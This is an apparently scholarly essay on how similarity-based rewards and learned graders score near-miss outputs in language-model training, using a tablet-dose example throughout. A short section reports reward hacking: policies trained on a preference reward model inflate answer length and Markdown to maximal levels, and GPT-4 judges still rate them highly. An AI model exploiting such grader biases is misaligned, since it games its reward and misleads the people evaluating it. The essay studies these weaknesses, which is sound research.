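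The other texts in a batch are mostly about other subjects, so topic and vocabulary are often enough to identify a text's partner. This training seldom requires the encoder to separate a sentence from its negation. A deeper cause, according to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), is that these models learn a word's meaning from the words around it. "Increase" and "decrease" appear in much the same contexts, as do "5 mg" and "50 mg".

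The same paper's remedy is further training on triples, each made up of a text, a second text to pull closer to it, and a third to push away. A language model writes the triples, which cover negation and hedging. This training can change the similarity scale considerably, but someone still chooses what to push away. A pharmacist would want triples that separate 5 mg from 50 mg, but the operator of a general search engine might prefer to keep the two doses close, since both belong in the results for the same drug.

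### Reversals, swapped roles and numbers

Tests of existing encoders usually set a correct paraphrase against a foil, a sentence that keeps most of the original wording but changes the meaning. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, generated over 13,000 foils by editing a graph of each sentence's meaning and turning the graph back into text. They kept only foils that a separate model confidently classed as contradicting the original, and two human annotators confirmed that nearly all of a sample differed in meaning. Across 29 encoders, the foil was at least as close to the original as the true paraphrase in the following shares of cases:

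| Change of meaning | Example, starting from "the big snake bites the tiger" | Foil at least as close |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "the small snake bites the tiger" | 31% |
| Negation | "the big snake does not bite the tiger" | 29% |
| Swapped roles | "the tiger bites the big snake" | 21% |
| Missing detail | "the big snake bites" | 10% |
| Broader term | "the big animal bites the tiger" | 9% |

Most encoders did well when the paraphrase kept nearly all the original words, and much worse when it was freely worded. A policy that answers correctly in its own words produces a freely worded paraphrase.

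Embedding similarity does worse on opinions. In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026), a language model wrote two companions for each of 875 statements by real participants, one giving the same opinion in new words and one giving the opposite opinion in the old words. The encoder BGE-large placed the matching opinion closer to the original in only 6.3% of cases, all-mpnet-base in 8.2% and e5-large-v2 in 26.7%. The best of the four, sentence-T5-XL, did so in 48.3%, which is about chance. A reward based on BGE-large would usually score a summary that reused a person's words but reversed their view above a faithful summary in new words.

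*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 13 encoders handle numbers when matching financial questions with answers. One question was "Who owns over 15% of the company?", and the two candidate answers gave an investor a 20% stake or a 5% stake. Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56%, and older types averaged 51%. Accuracy was highest for numbers such as 0.8, at 62%, and no better than chance for four-digit integers. This task is harder than telling 5 mg from 50 mg because the encoder must also represent the meaning of "over", so the figures don't translate directly into error rates for a reward that compares two answers.

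Newer and larger encoders don't reliably do better. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested more than 25 encoders on statements about categories and their relations. Qwen3-Embedding-4B chose the consistent statement in 71% of cases, but in only 52% when the alternative was a near-identical contradiction. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the figures were 39% and 16%.

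Standard tests can hide these weaknesses. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), the best embedding models scored about 88.5 out of 100 on ordinary sentence-similarity tests, as high as Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large language model. Li and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.54) between their ranking of encoders and the ranking on a popular general benchmark.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined software that uses a cosine threshold to decide whether two texts still mean the same. One deployed safety check was supposed to raise an alarm when the cosine between an instruction and its rewritten version fell below 0.60, but it caught none of 56 changes in meaning. "Withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" had a cosine of 0.96. The check did worst on weakened obligations, such as "must" changed to "should", and on changed quantities. Frias also tested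 an answer grader from the LlamaIndex software library, which accepts an answer if its cosine with the reference is at least 0.8. This amounts to a binary reward, and it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder.

The audit also gives evidence that embeddings encode negation, although differences in wording usually outweigh it. Reversing an instruction usually changes one or two words, while paraphrasing it changes nearly all of them, so an ordinary comparison mixes the effect of meaning with that of wording. When Frias matched the pairs for shared words, the reversal moved the vector further than the paraphrase in 29 of 36 comparisons. In the most direct contrast, the two strongest encoders gave a paraphrase a higher cosine than a reversal with a probability of 0.79 to 0.90. The test set had only ten pairs per condition and one annotator, so the exact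 figures are uncertain.

This suggests that when embedding similarity is used as a reward, the damage depends on how varied the policy's outputs are. If their wording differs widely, it will largely determine the ranking. If the policy has settled on one phrasing and its outputs differ only in the dose or in a "not", a strong encoder may rank them correctly. This is a conjecture, because these tests measured scores and did not train a policy.

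### Are cosine values arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more basic objection. They study recommender systems that give every user and item a vector and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Under one common training objective, you can double a coordinate in all the item vectors and halve it in all the user vectors without changing any predictions. Both versions score equally well on that objective, but the cosines between items differ.

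In the two-dimensional example, doubling the second coordinate turns the reference answer into (1, 2), A into (2, 2) and C into (1, 6). The cosine of A stays at 0.95, but that of C rises from 0.89 to 0.96, so the referral (C) now scores as more similar to the reference than the overdose (A) does. Steck and colleagues derive an extreme case in which one choice of scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0. A different training objective makes the cosines unique, though not necessarily good measures of similarity. The proofs cover only linear models, but Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

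Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training on one quantity and measuring another. Training that forces every item vector to have length 1 rules out the arbitrary versions, because stretching a coordinate would change the vectors' lengths. Contrastive training of sentence encoders generally works this way. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their directions. Bouhsine accepts the objection for recommender systems trained on dot products, and for deep networks in which several training techniques each impose a hidden scaling.

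The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since Steck and colleagues also propose training on the cosine as a remedy. Bouhsine's reply seems to meet their objection for most encoders that a developer would use as graders. But Bouhsine also claims that the resulting scores reflect genuine relationships of meaning, which doesn't follow, because a well-defined cosine can still be high for "withhold" and "administer".

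### Choosing an encoder

Two well-defined encoders can also rank similarity differently. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, needed to measure how similar people's descriptions of tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes, were to each other. They showed volunteers two pairs of descriptions and asked which pair was more similar in meaning, or whether they were equally similar. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 (Ada) matched the human votes on 83.6% of 1,447 comparisons. Sentence-BERT (SBERT), a widely used open encoder, matched them on 66.1%, and a version of the image-and-text model CLIP on 64.8%.

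The gap of 17.5 points means that Ada and SBERT produced different results on at least that share of the comparisons. A developer who replaces one with the other therefore changes the near-miss scale, even though the formula stays the same. Part of the gap may come from the scoring rule, which accepted an "equally similar" vote if the two cosines differed by less than 0.1. An encoder whose cosines lie close together meets that condition more easily. Ada also did better in a second analysis without this cutoff.

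The human judgments also came from only 31 people, all native English speakers in the United States or Britain, and most comparisons received a single vote. The result did not carry over to the statements about categories in *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?*, where Ada was right 50% of the time, while several small open encoders reached 63% to 66%.

Embedding similarity is a reasonable grader when many wordings are acceptable, the policy's usual mistakes are large ones such as straying off topic, and no single word decides whether the output is safe to use. Headlines and film dialogue come close to meeting these conditions. Dosing instructions, contract terms and summaries of someone's opinion don't, so the cosine alone isn't a reasonable grader for them. A developer could still use it to grade their general content and check the critical details by rule, as the Tibetan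 reward does with the script. In the tablet example, the reward would count the cosine only if the dose and frequency were right.

Frias recommends that, before using an encoder, people test it on pairs that share wording but differ in the decision, and on pairs that share the decision but not the wording. A pharmacist would test doses and contraindications, while a newspaper editor might test names, dates and who sued whom.

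## Which mistakes does a learned metric treat as mild?

A learned metric gets its scale of near misses from judgments of outputs by people or another model. It can learn to distinguish "5 mg" from "50 mg", even though they occur in similar texts, if the raters distinguished them and the training data contains enough such cases. The common designs are regression on ratings, preference reward models, and general language models that score closeness under written instructions.

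### Regression on ratings

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, built a small grader called PrefBERT to reward long, open-ended answers. It has 150 million parameters. It takes the reference answer and the output as one string, with a separator between them, and turns the pair into a single vector h. The score is

r̂ = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

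The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each training example has a rating s from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescale to r = (s − 1)/4. Training sets the weights w and the constant b to minimize the average of (r̂ − r)² over the examples.

The rescaling assumes that all steps on the rating scale are equal. Moving from a 1 to a 2 adds 0.25, the same as moving from a 4 to a 5, although the raters only picked a number and never compared the steps.

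The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the ratings an output would receive, so the score doesn't distinguish a mistake that raters disagree about from one that most consider moderate. Suppose three quarters of raters give the tenfold overdose a 4, because it differs from the reference by one character, and the rest, who know the drug, give it a 1. If a 4 counts as 0.75 and a 1 as 0, the best prediction is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0, or about 0.56. A mistake that nearly everyone considers half right would get a similar score.

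### Who rated PrefBERT's examples?

PrefBERT's 19,000 training examples come from MOCHA, a collection of answers to reading-comprehension questions, and from a dataset made for an evaluation model called Prometheus. Only one of these sources has human ratings, although Li and colleagues describe PrefBERT as trained on human ratings.

For *MOCHA*, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) hired workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers had to pass a short test and earned 40 cents for every ten answers they rated. They read a passage, a question, the correct answer and a model's answer, then rated how closely the information in the two answers matched, from 1 ("completely wrong") to 5 ("perfect"). Similarity was the official criterion, so the ratings weren't meant to measure how harmful a mistake was or how much effort it would take to correct.

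Some test items that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand show the resulting scale:

| Correct answer | Answer to rate | Workers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| "Rhinoceroses, buffalo, and elephants" | "Animals" | 4 |
| "a fencing master who kidnapped Norman" | "a fencing master who kidnapped Edward" | 3 |
| "She puts cotton in her ears" | "Her ears are cotton" | 2 |
| "be angry" | "Quinn will not be mad at Skylar" | 1 |

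Workers treated vague answers as mild mistakes, wrong names as half right, and reversals as complete failures. Someone who asked the question to learn the victim's name would hardly call a wrong name half right.

When several workers rated the same item, they agreed well, averaging 0.82 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But each training item received only one rating, so the data doesn't show which of those items people would dispute.

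In the part of MOCHA with the most arithmetic, the researchers removed every case in which the correct answer and the model's answer were both numbers, because two unequal numbers always meant a wrong answer. It was reasonable not to pay for those ratings, but removing the cases leaves a metric with fewer examples of wrong numbers to learn from, which matters if it will judge answers about doses. The researchers' own metric, LERC, gave full marks to "19" when the correct age was 18, while workers gave it a 1. LERC also gave "kind" 4.32 out of 5 when the correct answer was "mean". On the handwritten pairs, LERC still chose the better answer 80% of the time, compared with 66% for BERTScore. PrefBERT learned from the same collection and may share LERC's weakness with numbers.

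The Prometheus scores came from GPT-4. The dataset that Li and colleagues name pairs up older responses and, according to *Prometheus 2* (2024), reuses their existing scores. For the original dataset, described in *Prometheus* (2023), Kim, Shin and colleagues wrote 50 scoring rubrics. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 and wrote 20,000 instructions to match. For each instruction, GPT-4 then wrote a response to deserve each score from 1 to 5. Because the score was set before the response was written, the scale reflects GPT-4's idea of what a response worth 2 looks like.

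The notion of a mild mistake in this data may not be far from people's. The evaluation model that Kim and colleagues trained on the data had a correlation of 0.90 with human scores on 45 rubrics. But that model receives the rubric along with the response, while PrefBERT receives no rubric. The same joke might deserve a 5 on a rubric about humor and a 2 on a rubric about whether an email is formal enough to send to a boss, and PrefBERT can only learn a score in between. PrefBERT also doesn't receive the question or the passage, both of which the MOCHA workers used.

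### What a choice between two outputs reveals

Ratings can be unreliable. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, cite rank correlations of only 0.2 to 0.45 between annotators who rated the same translations under a detailed scheme. Many developers therefore ask people to choose the better of two outputs and train a preference reward model on the choices. Such a model takes a prompt and an output, usually without a reference answer, and produces a reward r. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links rewards to choices:

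P(people choose y over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

Training minimizes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. Only differences count, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing.

The formula sets the gap between two outputs' rewards according to how many people agree on which is better. If 75% of people choose B over A, the gap is log(0.75/0.25), or 1.1. At 90% it is 2.2, and at 99% it is 4.6. The strength of each person's preference has no effect. If everyone prefers a sentence without a typo to the same sentence with one, no finite gap is large enough. An answer that recommends a tenfold overdose may get a reward close to the correct answer's if half the raters overlook the error. A preference reward model therefore treats an output as a near miss when it divides raters, which can happen because the mistake is mild or because it is hard to spot.

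These gaps also depend on the formula's logistic curve, which makes the gap at 99% agreement 4.2 times the gap at 75%. With the bell curve of the normal distribution, it would be 3.4 times as large. People's choices about a single pair fit both curves equally well.

In most datasets, each pair has only one or a few labels, which give little more than an order. Suppose people rank three outputs from worst to best. Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1 fit that order, and so do 0, 0.9 and 1. If the three outputs form a GRPO group, the middle one has an advantage of −0.59 with the first set of rewards, so training would discourage it, and +0.59 with the second, so training would encourage it. The reward model has to infer the spacing between rewards from labels on similar pairs. That spacing therefore depends on who labelled them, because different groups of people choose differently.

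ReMedy, the translation metric of Tan and Monz, combines choices with ratings. Its loss is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − m), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the rewards of the better and worse translation and m is the difference between their human ratings. A larger difference in ratings requires a larger gap in reward to reach the same loss. ReMedy agreed with human judgments more often than a regression-trained metric with the same base model, by about 3 percentage points in comparisons of whole translation systems and 0.9 points for single translations.

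Two further steps affect how far apart ReMedy's scores are. Widening a gap that already has the right sign always lowers the loss, so the rewards kept growing during training. Tan and Monz therefore penalize rewards above 3 or below −3. They then convert each reward to a score between 0 and 1 with σ(r/τ), and pick the constant τ that spreads the scores as evenly as possible over 20 equal bins. This makes good translations easier to tell apart, but the final distance between two mistakes then depends partly on the choice to spread scores evenly, which doesn't come from the raters' judgments.

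### What "slightly better" adds

Annotators often record how much better one output is than another, but developers often discard this information. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama 3, whose developers collected four levels of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", then merged the top two and discarded pairs rated at the lower two. The discarded pairs are the most likely to contain two mistakes of similar severity.

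Liu and colleagues replace the yes-or-no label with a number Z between 0 and 1 and minimize

−Z log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) − (1 − Z) log σ(r(y′) − r(y))

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when σ(r(y) − r(y′)) equals Z. A label of 0.75 therefore trains the reward model toward a gap of 1.1 between the two rewards, and a tie, with Z = 0.5, trains it toward no gap. A tie can mark two mistakes as equally bad, which a forced choice cannot do. In the experiments, reward models were more accurate when trained with finer labels, and also when the training data included a certain share of ties.

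The labels need numerical values, so Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the output. They assume that annotators' labels average out to the true share, and compare this to a competition at an English fair where the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was one pound off. Unlike the weight of an ox, however, the severity of a mistake may depend on who suffers from it. The guideline also has annotators judge how many people would mind a mistake instead of how bad it is. An annotator who thinks that everyone would notice a trivial typo would have to choose the strongest label.

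Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, leave the labels in ordinary words and estimate from the data how large a gap each one stands for. Earlier methods set these values by hand. The developers of Llama 2, for instance, tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four levels of preference. Afsharrad and colleagues instead let training place thresholds ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃ along the line of possible gaps. If s is the gap r(y) − r(y′), then

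P(label k) = σ(ζₖ₊₁ − s) − σ(ζₖ − s)

for k = 1 ("slightly better"), 2 ("better") and 3 ("significantly better"), with ζ₄ set to infinity. Mirror-image thresholds handle the cases where y is worse. With thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, a gap of 2 gives "better" a probability of 35%, "significantly better" 27% and "slightly better" 20%.

Even this doesn't fully determine the spacing. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model already fits every label, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further, so they penalize large thresholds. The labels then inform the relative sizes of the gaps, and the penalty helps set the overall scale. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so only the relative sizes matter unless the reward has other parts.

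On a held-out set of 448 pairs, the method predicted the exact label 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. Adding thresholds to finished reward models instead achieved at best 16% and 49%, so exact agreement was low for every method.

The method had the best average score in seven of twelve comparisons with other ways of using the labels. Compared with a plain Bradley–Terry model, it reduced the number of wrongly ranked pairs on one benchmark from 433 to 282, and the average reward gap in those errors by 87%. Part of the 87% drop may only reflect a smaller reward scale, since the penalty on thresholds tends to shrink all gaps. These results don't measure how trained policies behave. The method also uses one set of thresholds for all annotators, so if pharmacists call a gap "significant" and others call it "slight", the model fits a compromise between them.

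### Asking a language model how close an answer is

A developer can also skip the ratings and instruct a general language model to judge responses. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *UniDoc* to train a model that answers questions about long documents, such as financial filings. The judge receives the question, the correct answer and the model's response. It first expands the correct answer into a full sentence, then writes the sentence that the response implies, and compares the two. If the correct answer is a number, an exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0, though 9.5 million counts as equal to 9,500,000. If it is text, the judge gives a similarity score from 0 to 1 and should give a 1 sparingly. A response that doesn't put its key answer in a box loses 0.3.

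Under these rules, a revenue figure off by 0.1% scores as low as one off by a factor of ten. An auditor may want that, but an investor looking for a rough estimate may not. A correct answer without a box scores 0.7, the same as a boxed answer that the judge rates 70% similar.

One of the rewards compared in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed judge prompt. The task is to write what a particular person would say next in a conversation, and the person's real reply is the reference. The judge extracts one to three key points from that reply and rates from 0 to 1 how well the output reflects each. The score is the average of these ratings minus a penalty, also from 0 to 1, for unsupported or conflicting content. Outputs that speak from another participant's perspective get 0, and the judge should reserve scores above 0.8 for outstanding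 matches.

This prompt might yield three key points for the tablets: 5 mg strength, one tablet, once a day. The overdose matches two, for an average of 0.67. A judge that rates the error as only a slight deviation might deduct 0.1 and give 0.57, while one that recognizes a dangerous change of meaning would deduct at least 0.7, which brings the score to 0.

The person who writes the prompt sets the explicit rules of the near-miss scale. The rest, including what counts as a slight deviation, comes from the judge's training. Outsiders can read the explicit rules and object to them, which is an advantage over PrefBERT. For example, a pharmacist could ask for a line that gives 0 to any wrong dose. But replacing the judge with another model may change the scale even if the prompt stays the same.

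### Are reward models and evaluation metrics the same thing?

For decades, researchers have built metrics to evaluate translations and summaries, largely apart from the people who build reward models. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that the two are the same kind of object, since both score generated text and the scores should match human judgment. Less than 10% of the two fields' citations are to each other's papers, and Gehrmann thinks each field repeats the other's mistakes.

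To test this, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, on a benchmark for reward models. The task was to pick the translation that people had rated higher, in pairs with close ratings. The table gives the percentage of correct picks for CometKiwi and the two strongest models from the original benchmark:

| Grader | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
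|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi rivaled or beat the much larger models on translations out of English but trailed them on translations into English. The larger models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. Still, the result suggests that ratings collected for a specific task can matter more than model size.

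In a second test with a similar result, Gehrmann asked language models whether a summary's content was attributable to the source article. Their answers correlated with human judgments at 0.50 at most, compared with 0.59 for a metric trained on judgments from the same dataset. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed only 73% of the time. Two judges from different companies may therefore share a scale that differs from people's, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scale is right.

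Gehrmann also distinguishes metrics, which usually measure one defined quality, from general reward models, which must also judge refusals and toxic language. This difference affects whose priorities count. Some metrics, such as xCOMET, learn from experts' labels of how severe each error is, while judgments about refusals and toxic language depend on the policies of the organization that deploys the reward model.

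### Length and style

Preference reward models tend to favor long and elaborately formatted answers. If annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the longer one about 0.4 more reward. The added length can then offset the reward lost to a mistake.

One recent test by Afsharrad and colleagues used RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers written in plainer or more elaborate styles. When the correct answer was more elaborate, all 36 reward models scored it higher between 69% and 91% of the time. When the incorrect answer was more elaborate, 34 of the 36 scored the correct one higher less than half the time. Learned thresholds didn't reliably solve the problem.

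Li and colleagues measured the effect on trained policies. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with different rewards:

| Reward used in training | Average words per answer | Answers with Markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 194 | 29% |
| ROUGE-L | 182 | 22% |
| BERTScore | 180 | 24% |
| PrefBERT | 258 | 81% |
| Preference reward model | 710 | 67% |

By step 60 of training, the policy with the preference reward model was already writing answers of the maximum permitted length. GPT-4, as a judge, gave its answers 3.99 out of 5 and the PrefBERT policy's answers 3.98. Four of the paper's authors, who didn't know which model had written which answer, gave them 2.55 and 3.36 respectively. GPT-4 and the human annotators used the same criteria, which included conciseness, so including it in the instructions was not enough to stop GPT-4 from rating long answers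 highly.

PrefBERT's milder effect on length may come from its data, because Kim and colleagues tried to keep length uniform across the five scores. Formatting had no similar control, and PrefBERT led to even more Markdown than the preference reward model did. The annotators often found the formatted answers more readable, but someone listening through a voice assistant would gain nothing from the headings and bullet points.

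## What do people's similarity judgments measure, and can they set a reward?

People who choose the better of two answers may respond to length or formatting as much as to the mistakes. A developer can ask them the narrower question of how similar an output is to the reference answer. Their reply is an elicited similarity judgment. Asking this seems the most direct way to find out which answers people consider close, but philosophers and psychologists have long disputed whether the question has a definite meaning.

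### Alike in what respect?

Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, argued that similarity has no definite meaning until someone says in what respect two things are alike. Suppose that two things are more alike the more properties they share, and that membership in any set counts as a property. In a world of n things, every pair then shares exactly 2^(n−2) properties. With four things, each pair shares four, so all pairs are equally similar. For some pairs to be more similar than others, someone has to decide which properties matter and how much, and the answer varies with the person and the purpose. At an airport check-in, a spectator may compare bags by shape and color, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination.

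Specifying the respect in which two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but Goodman points out that it also makes the word "similar" superfluous. Two prescriptions that are similar in having the same daily dose simply have the same daily dose. A developer who can name the respect that matters may therefore be able to check it with a rule, without asking anyone to judge similarity.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, took the criticism seriously but replied that comparing two things helps to fix the respects in which they are compared. People agree fairly well when they rate similarity, and their ratings change systematically. For example, people judge a snake and a raccoon more alike when they think of both as pets. *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) also concludes that the criticism doesn't justify dismissing similarity.

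These replies may show that similarity is still worth studying in psychology, but a developer still has to worry that raters will compare things in the wrong respect. Medin and colleagues cite a study in which novices grouped physics problems by surface features and experts grouped them by underlying principle. Laypeople and pharmacists might differ in the same way when they judge which prescriptions are similar.

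### Tversky's contrast model

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, put the choice of respects into a formula. If item x has the set of features X and item y has the set Y, the similarity of x to y is

S(x, y) = θ f(X ∩ Y) − α f(X − Y) − β f(Y − X)

X ∩ Y contains the features the items share, X − Y those that only x has, and Y − X those that only y has. The function f gives the weight of a set of features, which in the simplest version is the sum of their weights. The constants θ, α and β set how much each set counts.

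In the tablet example, the reference answer has three features: one tablet, 5 mg strength, once daily. Output A (the overdose) differs only in strength. Output B has the right strength but says half a tablet, twice daily. Output C has a single feature, the advice to ask a pharmacist. With θ = 1 and α = β = 0.5, the similarities to the reference are as follows:

| Output | Every feature weighs 1 | Tablet strength weighs 10 |
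|---|---|---|
| A (overdose) | 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 | 2 − 5 − 5 = −8 |
| B (two half tablets) | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 |
| C (referral) | 0 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −2 | 0 − 0.5 − 6 = −6.5 |

Equal weights give the same order as word overlap. Weighting strength more heavily puts the overdose last, where a cautious patient might want it. Both columns use the same formula, so the near-miss scale depends on who chooses the weights.

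Tversky also gives a version that runs from 0 to 1:

f(X ∩ Y) / [f(X ∩ Y) + α f(X − Y) + β f(Y − X)]

If the features are words and both constants are 0.5, this formula is the F1 score used in ROUGE, except for how it treats word order. F1 therefore gives equal weight to a word the output adds and a word it leaves out.

People's similarity judgments are less symmetric. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. When two groups of 77 students rated 21 pairs of countries, the average rating was higher if the less prominent country came first. Tversky attributed this to people focusing on the first item, which makes its distinctive features lower the similarity more than those of the second (α > β).

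The wording of a grading question could therefore change the scale. Suppose that α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, and that one output adds a false fourth feature to the reference's three while another omits one of the three. If graders are asked how similar the output is to the reference, the addition scores 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 and the omission scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. If they are asked how similar the reference is to the output, the scores are 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 and 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so the gap grows from 0.4 to 1.6. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot reproduce this difference.

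The other options can also affect which item people judge most similar. Tversky asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. With Norway in place of Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky thought that the new option changed how people grouped the countries, and that the grouping changed how similar they seemed.

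*Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) reproduced the pattern with larger samples, although the average effect was only 4.75%. It also tested a simpler explanation, that Norway takes votes from Sweden because the two appeal to the same people. Ranking all the options rules out such vote-splitting, and no effect remained in the rankings, although Tversky had reported that it did. Under either explanation, if raters pick the one output closest to the reference from a group that contains two nearly identical overdoses, the overdoses may split the vote and each may seem less close than it would alone. Ranking the outputs avoids this.

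### From answers to a matrix

In the simplest format, people rate pairs of items. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) describes studies in which participants rated the similarity of two objects from 0 to 10, and others in which they arranged pictures on a screen, placing similar ones close together. Averaging over participants gives one number per pair, and these numbers form a similarity matrix, a table with a row and a column for every item.

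To set a reward, a developer needs only the row of similarity ratings for the reference answer. If people's average ratings out of 10 were 9 for the overdose, 6 for the two half tablets and 1 for the referral, the developer could divide by 10 and use 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 as rewards.

Ratings work well only if participants use the scale alike and can put a number on how similar two things seem. As *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) notes, choosing the odd one out of three items requires neither. But *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) points out that such choices don't directly yield a matrix, so researchers fit a model to them. In the usual model, each pair of items has a similarity s, and the probability that people reject item k and keep i and j together is

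exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_ij) + exp(s_ik) + exp(s_jk)]

If the reference and the overdose have a similarity of 2, and the referral has a similarity of 0 to each, people will reject the referral about 79% of the time. Fitting estimates the similarities from such percentages.

The model treats picking the odd one out as equivalent to picking the most similar pair. One of Tversky's results gives some reason to doubt this. When students chose the more similar of two pairs of countries, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When another group chose the more different pair, 70% also chose the two Germanys. People seem to give shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference, so asking for the worst match may not be the reverse of asking for the best.

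In another format, people see two pairs and choose the pair whose members are more alike. The Bradley–Terry formula can turn these choices into numbers if it treats each pair as a competing output. When both pairs contain the reference answer, people are choosing which of two outputs is closer to it. *AlignFace* (2026), a face-similarity metric, uses this version. Some participants judged overall similarity, while others judged similarity on one of 20 attributes. Naming the attribute specifies the respect in which the faces are compared, which Goodman found missing from similarity judgments.

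*AlignFace* discarded comparisons in which between 30% and 70% of participants chose the same face, along with comparisons that had fewer than three ratings and responses from inattentive participants. This makes the data cleaner but overstates how much people agreed. If raters split 60 to 40 on a comparison between two wrong prescriptions, the same rule would remove it from the training data, even though it might be the comparison that patients and pharmacists most needed to discuss.

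Collecting the judgments is expensive. In *Words are all you need?*, Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022) calculate that covering every pair of 50,000 images once would require about 1.25 billion judgments. A reward needs far fewer because each output is compared only with its reference, but the policy keeps producing new outputs. A run of 1,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight outputs per prompt, produces 512,000 outputs. In practice, the developer would collect judgments on a sample and train a model to predict the rest. The result is again a learned metric, one that predicts similarity.

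Marjieh and colleagues propose a cheaper substitute, in which people describe each item once and similarity is computed from a language model's embeddings of those descriptions. For images, audio and video, the resulting similarities matched human judgments better than the typical network trained on those media did. For text, however, this method would bring back the trouble embeddings have with numbers and negation.

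### How far do people agree?

The *Human-Aligned Similarity Benchmark* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026, in *Aligned Machine*) tests embedding models against the public's judgments. The researchers recruited 115 people through social media. Each person chose the more similar of two pairs 25 times, for a total of 2,875 choices, and could not call the pairs equally similar. The items were single English words and pictures of what they name.

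Seven text embedding models agreed with people on 57% to 69% of the comparisons between pairs of words. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did best. Five models that handle both images and text averaged between 52% and 57% over all types of comparison. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that embeddings only partly match human judgments of meaning.

That conclusion needs a figure for how well people match one another. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

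κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of cases in which two people agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance. In the benchmark, 161 comparisons received exactly two answers, and the two people agreed on 52.8% of them. They would agree on about 50% by chance, so kappa is 0.028/0.5, or 0.056. For comparisons with three answers, a related measure came to 0.077. Both values are close to 0, the value expected if people agreed only by chance.

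Such low agreement limits how often any model can match individual answers. Suppose that in every comparison 62% of people prefer one option. Two people chosen at random then agree 0.62² + 0.38², or about 53%, of the time, much as they did here. The best possible model would always pick the more popular option, and it would match individual answers only 62% of the time. If overall agreement is the same but some comparisons divide people more evenly than others, the limit is lower still.

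Nearly all the comparisons with two or three answers mixed words and images, so this limit doesn't apply to the text models' 57% to 69%. The comparisons that used only words or only images had around ten answers each. The published spread of those answers implies that two people agreed roughly 60% of the time, which puts the limit for these comparisons at about 72%. A model that scores 69% would be close to that limit, while one that scores 57% would have clear room to improve. This calculation assumes that the benchmark scores models against individual answers, as its definition of agreement states. However, one of the benchmark's captions refers to the majority answer, and a perfect model could score well above 72% against that.

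The low agreement could mean that people see similarity differently or that they often choose almost at random. Li, Groos and Bent favor the first explanation, but no participant saw the same comparison twice, so the data can't show whether individuals are consistent. The researchers also paired the words at random, and many people probably have no firm opinion about which of two unrelated pairs is more alike. When setting a reward, using more raters would average out random choices, but stable differences of opinion would call for a rule on how to combine them.

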